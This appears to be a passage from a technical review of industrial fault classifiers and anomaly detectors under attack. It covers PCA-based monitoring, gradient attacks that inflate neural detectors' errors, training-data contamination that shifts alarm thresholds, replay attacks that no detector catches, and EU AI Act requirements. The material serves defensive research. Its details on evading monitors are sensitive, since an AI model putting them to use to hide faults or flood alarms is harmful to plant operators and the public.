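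The effect of an attack depends just as much on the alarm rule. With one window every three minutes, a classifier that wrongly reports a fault in 1% of normal windows would raise about five false alarms a day, so a plant may wait for three fault labels in a row before raising an alarm. If each window under attack independently has a 20% chance of being classified correctly, three correct labels in a row occur within the 20 windows only about 11% of the time. The plant would then miss 89% of the faults, compared with 1.2% if a single fault label were enough to raise the alarm.

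An attack that fails to hide a fault can still delay its diagnosis. If windows are independent and an alarm is raised at the first fault label, the first correct label comes on average in the fifth window, 12 minutes after the first window. Some delay occurs even without an attack, because Pozdnyakov and colleagues label each window by its last reading, so the first window labelled as a fault contains 31 readings from before the fault began.

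These calculations assume that the wrong label is always "normal". If the attack makes the classifier mistake one fault for another, as with faults 4 and 11, the alarm still sounds and the fault is not missed. In this example, an accuracy of 20% could therefore mean that anywhere from none to 89% of faults are missed. Researchers could resolve this for the Tennessee Eastman process by reporting, for each of the 2,800 runs in the extended dataset, whether an alarm sounded within an hour of the fault and whether it identified the right fault.

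Bezyrgiannidis and colleagues suggest that the factory fan's badly fitting shaft can escape detection because the network labelled 68.7% of the windows "normal". But the recording lasted about 16 days, and the network gave the other 31.3% of the windows a fault label. Unless the plant required a very long run of fault labels before raising an alarm, one would almost certainly have sounded, though the engineers might have checked the wrong part.

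## Anomaly detectors in plant monitoring

A fault classifier can only identify faults that occur in its training data, and most plants have few recordings of serious faults. An anomaly detector needs no fault recordings because it learns from normal operation. It scores each new set of readings by how far it departs from the normal pattern and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. It can therefore detect a fault that nobody has recorded, although the alarm does not identify the fault.

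With detectors, it is also harder to say what counts as an error. Suppose someone slightly alters the readings of a healthy plant and the detector raises an alarm. The alarm is false if it means that the process has a fault, but correct if it means that something is wrong with the process or its data. *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability* (Tariq, Le and Woo, 2022) counts such an alarm as an error, while *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) counts it as a detection. A very sensitive detector would therefore do badly in the first study and well in the second.

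### Principal components and reconstruction errors

By the early 1990s, process engineers had an established way to monitor plants with principal component analysis (PCA). It relies on the fact that a plant's sensors rarely vary independently. From normal data, the method finds the few directions in which the readings vary most, then checks each new set of readings in two ways. Let x be the standardised readings at one time step, pᵢ the directions it keeps (each of length 1), and λᵢ the variance of normal data along pᵢ:

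T² = Σᵢ (pᵢ · x)² / λᵢ

SPE = ‖x − Σᵢ (pᵢ · x) pᵢ‖²

Hotelling's T² measures how far the readings are from their average along the directions kept, relative to normal variation. The squared prediction error measures the part of the readings that lies outside those directions.

Take a reactor whose temperature and pressure have a correlation of 0.9. The main direction is "both rise together", with a variance of 1.9. The other is "one rises while the other falls", with a variance of only 0.1, and the method drops it. If normal data are Gaussian, 0.1% of normal readings exceed 10.8 for T², and 0.1% exceed 1.08 for SPE. With these limits, three pairs of readings (in standard deviations from the mean) give:

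| Temperature | Pressure | T² | SPE | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +2 | 4.2 | 0 | None |
| +4 | +4 | 16.8 | 0 | T² |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | SPE |

In the last row, each sensor is only one standard deviation from its mean, so a limit on either sensor alone would not flag these readings. But the combination almost never occurs in normal operation, and SPE detects it easily. Such monitoring catches some of the infeasible perturbations that a per-reading budget allows.

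An autoencoder replaces the straight directions with a network and uses the reconstruction error ‖x − Dec(Enc(x))‖² as the score. If the encoder and decoder are linear and training minimises this error, the score is the same as SPE. A nonlinear autoencoder can also follow curved relations. For example, the flow through a valve grows with the square root of the pressure difference. This flexibility may also let the network learn to reconstruct some abnormal readings well, which keeps their scores low. Other neural detectors forecast the next reading and use the forecast error as the score.

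### Choosing the threshold

A detector that decides every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day. If 0.1% of normal readings exceed the threshold, it raises about 3 false alarms a day, and at 1% it raises about 29. In a plant with one real fault a month, that means about 86 false alarms per real fault at 0.1% and 864 at 1%. Blakely therefore sets a limit on false alarms in advance and measures what share of the disturbed readings the detector flags.

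Many studies instead report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a disturbed reading gets a higher score than a normal one. A detector can have a high AUC and still be useless. Suppose 4% of normal readings score higher than every disturbed reading, and the other 96% score lower than all of them. The AUC is 0.96, but the detector finds no disturbed readings at any false-alarm budget below 4%. Finding any would mean accepting at least 115 false alarms a day.

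The threshold also depends on the training data being normal. Suppose an engineer sets it at the score that 10 of 10,000 training readings exceed. If 20 of the 10,000 come from an unnoticed attack and have the highest scores, the threshold falls in the middle of them, and the detector will miss about half of similar readings later. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) tests 11 detectors on data from a water-treatment test plant after contaminating their training data with attack samples or noise. A detector's performance with clean training data did not predict how well it withstood the contamination. PCA and isolation forest, which looks for readings that a few random splits can separate from the rest, were among the more stable methods, while tuned neural detectors ranked in the middle.

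A plant can also set a different threshold for each sensor, and the choice of thresholds affects how much protection it gets at a similar rate of false alarms. Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos (2018), in *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, predicted each sensor's reading from the others and raised an alarm when the difference exceeded that sensor's threshold. When they chose the thresholds only to meet a target number of false alarms, an attacker who knew the whole system could still falsify critical readings considerably. They then tightened the thresholds where undetected tampering did the most harm and loosened them where it did the least, which substantially reduced the harm without many more false alarms.

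### The 2022 attacks on neural detectors

Tariq and colleagues attacked three neural detectors with FGSM and PGD. They limited changes to 0.1 on standardised data and ran PGD for 40 steps. They describe their study as the first to show that such detectors are vulnerable, although they cite a 2020 study of autoencoders under iterative FGSM. MSCRED is a convolutional and recurrent autoencoder, and MTAD-GAT is a graph neural network that models the relations between channels. The table shows their F1 scores. For the last column, they computed the perturbations on a simpler surrogate model.

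| Detector and data | No attack | FGSM | PGD | PGD, surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCRED, simulated series | 0.890 | 0.493 | 0.492 | 0.655 |
| MTAD-GAT, Mars rover | 0.950 | 0.719 | 0.687 | 0.727 |
| MTAD-GAT, soil-moisture satellite | 0.894 | 0.804 | 0.775 | 0.815 |
| MTAD-GAT, computer servers | 0.999 | 0.803 | 0.665 | 0.749 |

The third detector, CLMPPCA, was used by the Korean Aerospace Research Institute to monitor a satellite. It forecasts the satellite's telemetry and raises an alarm when the forecast error is too large. PGD multiplied this error by 5 to 42 across ten subsystems according to the paper's table, although the text gives a maximum of twentyfold. With a surrogate, the factor was 2 to 26. The errors always exceeded the threshold, so the detector treated everything as an anomaly. The researchers reported this to the detector's developers, who reproduced it on the deployed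 system. The system was offline when the paper was written, while the developers looked for a defence.

The attacks increase the detectors' errors, so most of the damage here is false alarms. The study therefore shows that an attacker can trigger alarms almost at will. It provides much less evidence about whether an attacker could hide a real fault, though operators who get constant false alarms may ignore the detector or switch it off, which would have a similar effect.

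The F1 scores are hard to interpret. The researchers report that MSCRED flagged everything under attack. About 1.1% of readings in the simulated data are anomalous, so a detector that flags everything has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.011 and an F1 score of about 0.02. The paper instead gives a recall of 0.500 and a precision of 0.487, which would fit a detector that flags nothing if the researchers averaged the scores over the normal and anomalous classes. The abstract's claim that performance fell to "as low as 0%" also does not match the tables, where the lowest F1 score is 0.492. The forecast errors for the satellite are more direct evidence.

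The same budget would do limited harm to the SPE check in the two-sensor example. If the attacker moves temperature and pressure by 0.1 in opposite directions, always away from the normal pattern, the share of normal readings that exceed the limit rises from 0.1% to about 0.45%, which raises false alarms from 3 to 13 a day. This does not show that PCA is safe, because with dozens of closely related channels, many small changes would add up to a larger effect. The study tested only neural-network detectors.

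### Eleven detectors on a simulator and a real plant

Blakely, at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, used the Tennessee Eastman simulator, with 53 channels, and a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium, with 143. The 11 detectors come from four families:

- **Classical:** Hotelling's T², PCA reconstruction error, isolation forest, and a change-point detector that scores how quickly readings change.
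- **Neural:** an autoencoder and an LSTM forecaster.
- **Dependency:** a Bayesian network and a detector that checks correlations and whether one channel helps to predict another.
- **Causal:** three methods that learn a graph of which channels influence which (DYNOTEARS, NTS-NOTEARS and PCMCI+).

Blakely derived nine disturbances from a safety analysis of the sodium facility and applied them to recordings of normal operation. Two of them need equipment that the simulator does not have. The size of each disturbance depends on the channel's normal operating range and on which of four severity levels is used. At the first level, the false values vary about as much as the channel does. At the second, their standard deviation is a sixth of the channel's range, or about 6.7 °C for a temperature that ranges over 40 °C.

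The second level is the most informative because the false values are often unusual but never leave the range. An alarm that checks only each sensor's range detected nothing at this level. Even at the highest level, its median detection rate over eight disturbances was only 0.109, though it raised no false alarms.

The table shows the share of disturbed readings that the best detector in each family flagged at the second level, with a false-alarm limit of 0.1%. It omits PCMCI+, which produced too few distinct scores to set a threshold this precisely. It also omits the ninth disturbance, a replay of earlier readings, because every detection rate was 0.00 on both processes.

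| Disturbance | Plant: classical | Plant: neural | Plant: dependency | Plant: causal | Simulator: classical | Simulator: neural | Simulator: dependency | Simulator: causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several thermocouples moved together | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 1.00 | – | – | – | – |
| Oscillating flow | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Changes that imitate an operator | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
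| Unstable control loop | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Related channels moved together | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Physically implausible values | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.00 | – | – | – | – |
| Falling sensor precision | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sensor drift with dropouts | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

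On the simulator, the classical family reached a detection rate of 1.00 on six of the seven disturbances, and the neural family reached about 0.9 or more on two. On the plant, the neural family exceeded 0.10 on only four of nine, and two of those four rates round to 0.10. Blakely concludes that detection rates on the simulator do not carry over to the plant. A 2026 benchmark of 30 detectors by Hartung and others, which Blakely cites, had found the same for ordinary process faults.

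The table supports this conclusion for the neural, dependency and causal families, but the best classical detectors lost very little. They still reached 1.00 on seven of the plant's nine disturbances. Of the seven disturbances that both processes share, only the oscillating flow became much harder to detect. Each figure is the best of four detectors, though, and the best one may differ from row to row. A plant that ran all four, each with an allowed false-alarm rate of 0.1%, could get up to 12 false alarms a day instead of the 3 from a single detector.

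No detector family caught the replay. This is expected because replayed readings are genuine readings from an earlier time. A detector that uses only the readings gives them the same scores as when the sensors first recorded them. If every channel comes from the same earlier period, even a perfect model of normal operation would find no anomaly. The remedy probably has to come from outside the detector, for example from a data connection that proves when each reading was taken.

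#### What the detection rates mean

The figures are shares of readings, so a detector can flag only a few readings and still reveal a disturbance. Most disturbances affect all 120 readings in an hour. A detector that decides on each reading and has a rate of 0.12 would raise about 14 alarms in that hour, compared with one false alarm every eight hours in normal operation, and operators would probably notice. Even a rate of 0.01 is ten times the normal alarm rate, although one extra alarm in an hour is easy to dismiss. The neural detectors' results on the plant are poor, but some are better than the table suggests.

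The false-alarm budget is also stricter for the LSTM than for most of the other detectors. The LSTM produces 144 scores a day, about one-twentieth as many as a detector that scores every reading, so a budget of 0.1% allows it roughly one false alarm a week. A plant that accepts three false alarms a day could let the LSTM exceed its threshold on 2% of normal decisions, and it would catch more.

The results for physically implausible values show why the budget matters. The autoencoder has an AUC of 0.965 on this disturbance, which looks excellent, yet at a budget of 0.1% the better of the two neural detectors flags only about a tenth of the disturbed readings at the second level. (The AUC may not refer to the same level of severity.)

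The change-point detector had an AUC of 1.000 on four disturbances but about 0.44 on the implausible values, which is worse than guessing. This disturbance fixes sensors at a constant value, which changes less than a healthy, slightly noisy reading. The detector also missed constant offsets, which do not affect the difference between one reading and the next. PCA reconstruction, which compares levels, detected the implausible values perfectly. Operators who want to run only a few detectors should therefore choose ones that measure different things, even if one has a lower average AUC.

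A simulator may still help to choose between detectors. At the 0.1% budget, roughly three-quarters of detector pairs had the same order on the simulator as on the plant, and about 22% had a different order. This ranking combines all four levels of severity. At the second level alone, the agreement over all budgets was weaker and could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.16), and Blakely claims a positive association but not a significant one. The order was more stable between the two plants than between two disturbances on the same plant.

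#### Limits of the study

The study is a preprint that Blakely has submitted to the IEEE. Generative AI models wrote the analysis software and drafted parts of the text, and Blakely states that he verified all of it.

The disturbances are not optimised against any detector, so the results do not show how well the classical detectors would withstand an attacker who knows them. Tariq and colleagues did optimise their attacks, but tested no classical detectors and set no false-alarm budget. Ghafouri and colleagues found that detectors based on linear regression were also vulnerable to an attacker with full knowledge, which is some reason for caution. A rate of 1.00 in the table is therefore not evidence of adversarial robustness in the sense used in the earlier sections.

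The test periods lie inside the training period, so each detector was trained on the unaltered version of the test data. Blakely also set the thresholds on training data. On new data, normal readings would probably get higher anomaly scores, and the real false-alarm rate could exceed the budget. If it rose from 0.1% to 0.5%, the plant would get 14 false alarms a day. This problem is usually worst for models that fit their training data closely, so it seems more likely to have improved the neural detectors' results than to explain why they were poor, but Blakely did not measure it.

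The neural family may have done badly simply because Blakely tested only two small networks, each in one configuration, and never tuned their main settings. The autoencoder compresses the readings into four latent values, while PCA keeps enough directions to explain 95% of the variance. If normal operation of a plant with 143 channels varies in more than four ways, the autoencoder will reconstruct even normal readings badly, which raises the threshold. Similarly, the causal detectors received only 20 to 30 channels, so they cannot detect disturbances in the others.

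Finally, the plant was in steady operation in 96.4% of the recorded segments, with no start-ups or shutdowns. These conditions suit PCA, which assumes that one fixed pattern describes normal operation. Blakely expects the order of the families to reverse in a plant that often changes its operating mode. Krasnikov, Meitz and Bagheri (2026) offer some support for this in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Process-Complex Industrial Time Series*, where autoencoders consistently did better than isolation forest on data from production machinery that runs through several stages. They compared the autoencoders with only one classical method and tested no attacks, but the two studies together suggest that the right detector depends on how much the process varies.

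### Attacks and faulty data

Sensors drift, get stuck and lose data much more often than anyone attacks them. *Quantifying Robustness* (2025) argues that work on adversarial robustness has limited practical relevance to industry because its assumptions are unrealistic. The paper proposes a benchmark for industrial forecasting that tests models with poor data instead. Dix and others had earlier tested industrial time-series classifiers by making the data gradually worse, which can show how much wear or data loss a model tolerates.

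Good results on faulty data and good results under attack do not imply each other. In the Tennessee Eastman benchmark, the regularised network withstood moderate noise but not the strongest attacks. A model that withstands attacks may also fail on faulty data, because a fault can be far larger than any perturbation budget. For example, a model may withstand every change of up to 0.1 standard deviations and still fail when a temperature sensor gets stuck while the reactor warms up by two standard deviations.

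Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, tested whether training against attacks helps with faults. Dix is one of the co-authors. They trained five forecasting architectures on four datasets and simulated eight faults:

- wrong values, such as drift, noise and spikes;
- wrong timing, where part of a signal runs too fast or too slow;
- lost information, from stuck sensors or missing data.

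For each model, the researchers divided the forecast error with a fault by the error without one and took the highest of the eight ratios. Adversarial training with PGD lowered this ratio for air-quality and wind-turbine data, where wrong values, especially noise, did the most harm. It raised the ratio for road-traffic data, where stuck sensors and missing data did the most harm. Both effects persisted when they repeated the training and search two more times. This pattern makes sense because PGD trains a model on small changes to values, not on gaps in the data.

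Adversarial training reduced the error of the traffic forecasts both with and without faults, but the ratio of the error with faults to the error without them rose because the error without faults fell by a larger proportion. For example, if the error without a fault falls from 1.0 to 0.8 and the error with a fault falls from 1.5 to 1.3, the ratio rises from 1.5 to about 1.6. For a plant, the error during a fault probably matters more than the ratio.

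Training on simulated faults also gave mixed results, reducing the ratio on the traffic data but helping in only some training runs on the air-quality and wind-turbine data. Windmann and colleagues left attacks out of their fault tests, and all their models forecast values instead of raising alarms, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to anomaly detectors. A detector should usually raise an alarm when a sensor fails, whereas a forecaster should keep forecasting as if the sensor still worked.

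### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. It separately requires them to resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial samples and the manipulation of training data. Testing a detector only with noisy or missing data therefore does not cover the requirement to resist attacks.

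Many industrial detectors fall outside these rules. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It does not list chemical plants or factories, but an AI system there can still be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product that needs an independent assessment before sale. The Act's recitals give water pressure monitoring as an example of a safety component, but exclude components used only for cybersecurity. A detector in a waterworks could therefore be high-risk if it is used to protect the pipes, but not if it is used only to detect cyber intrusions.

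The requirements do not apply yet. Under the Act as amended by the 2026 Omnibus, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products. Article 15 sets no perturbation budget, false-alarm rate or minimum detection rate, so developers will have to justify their own choices or rely on technical standards.
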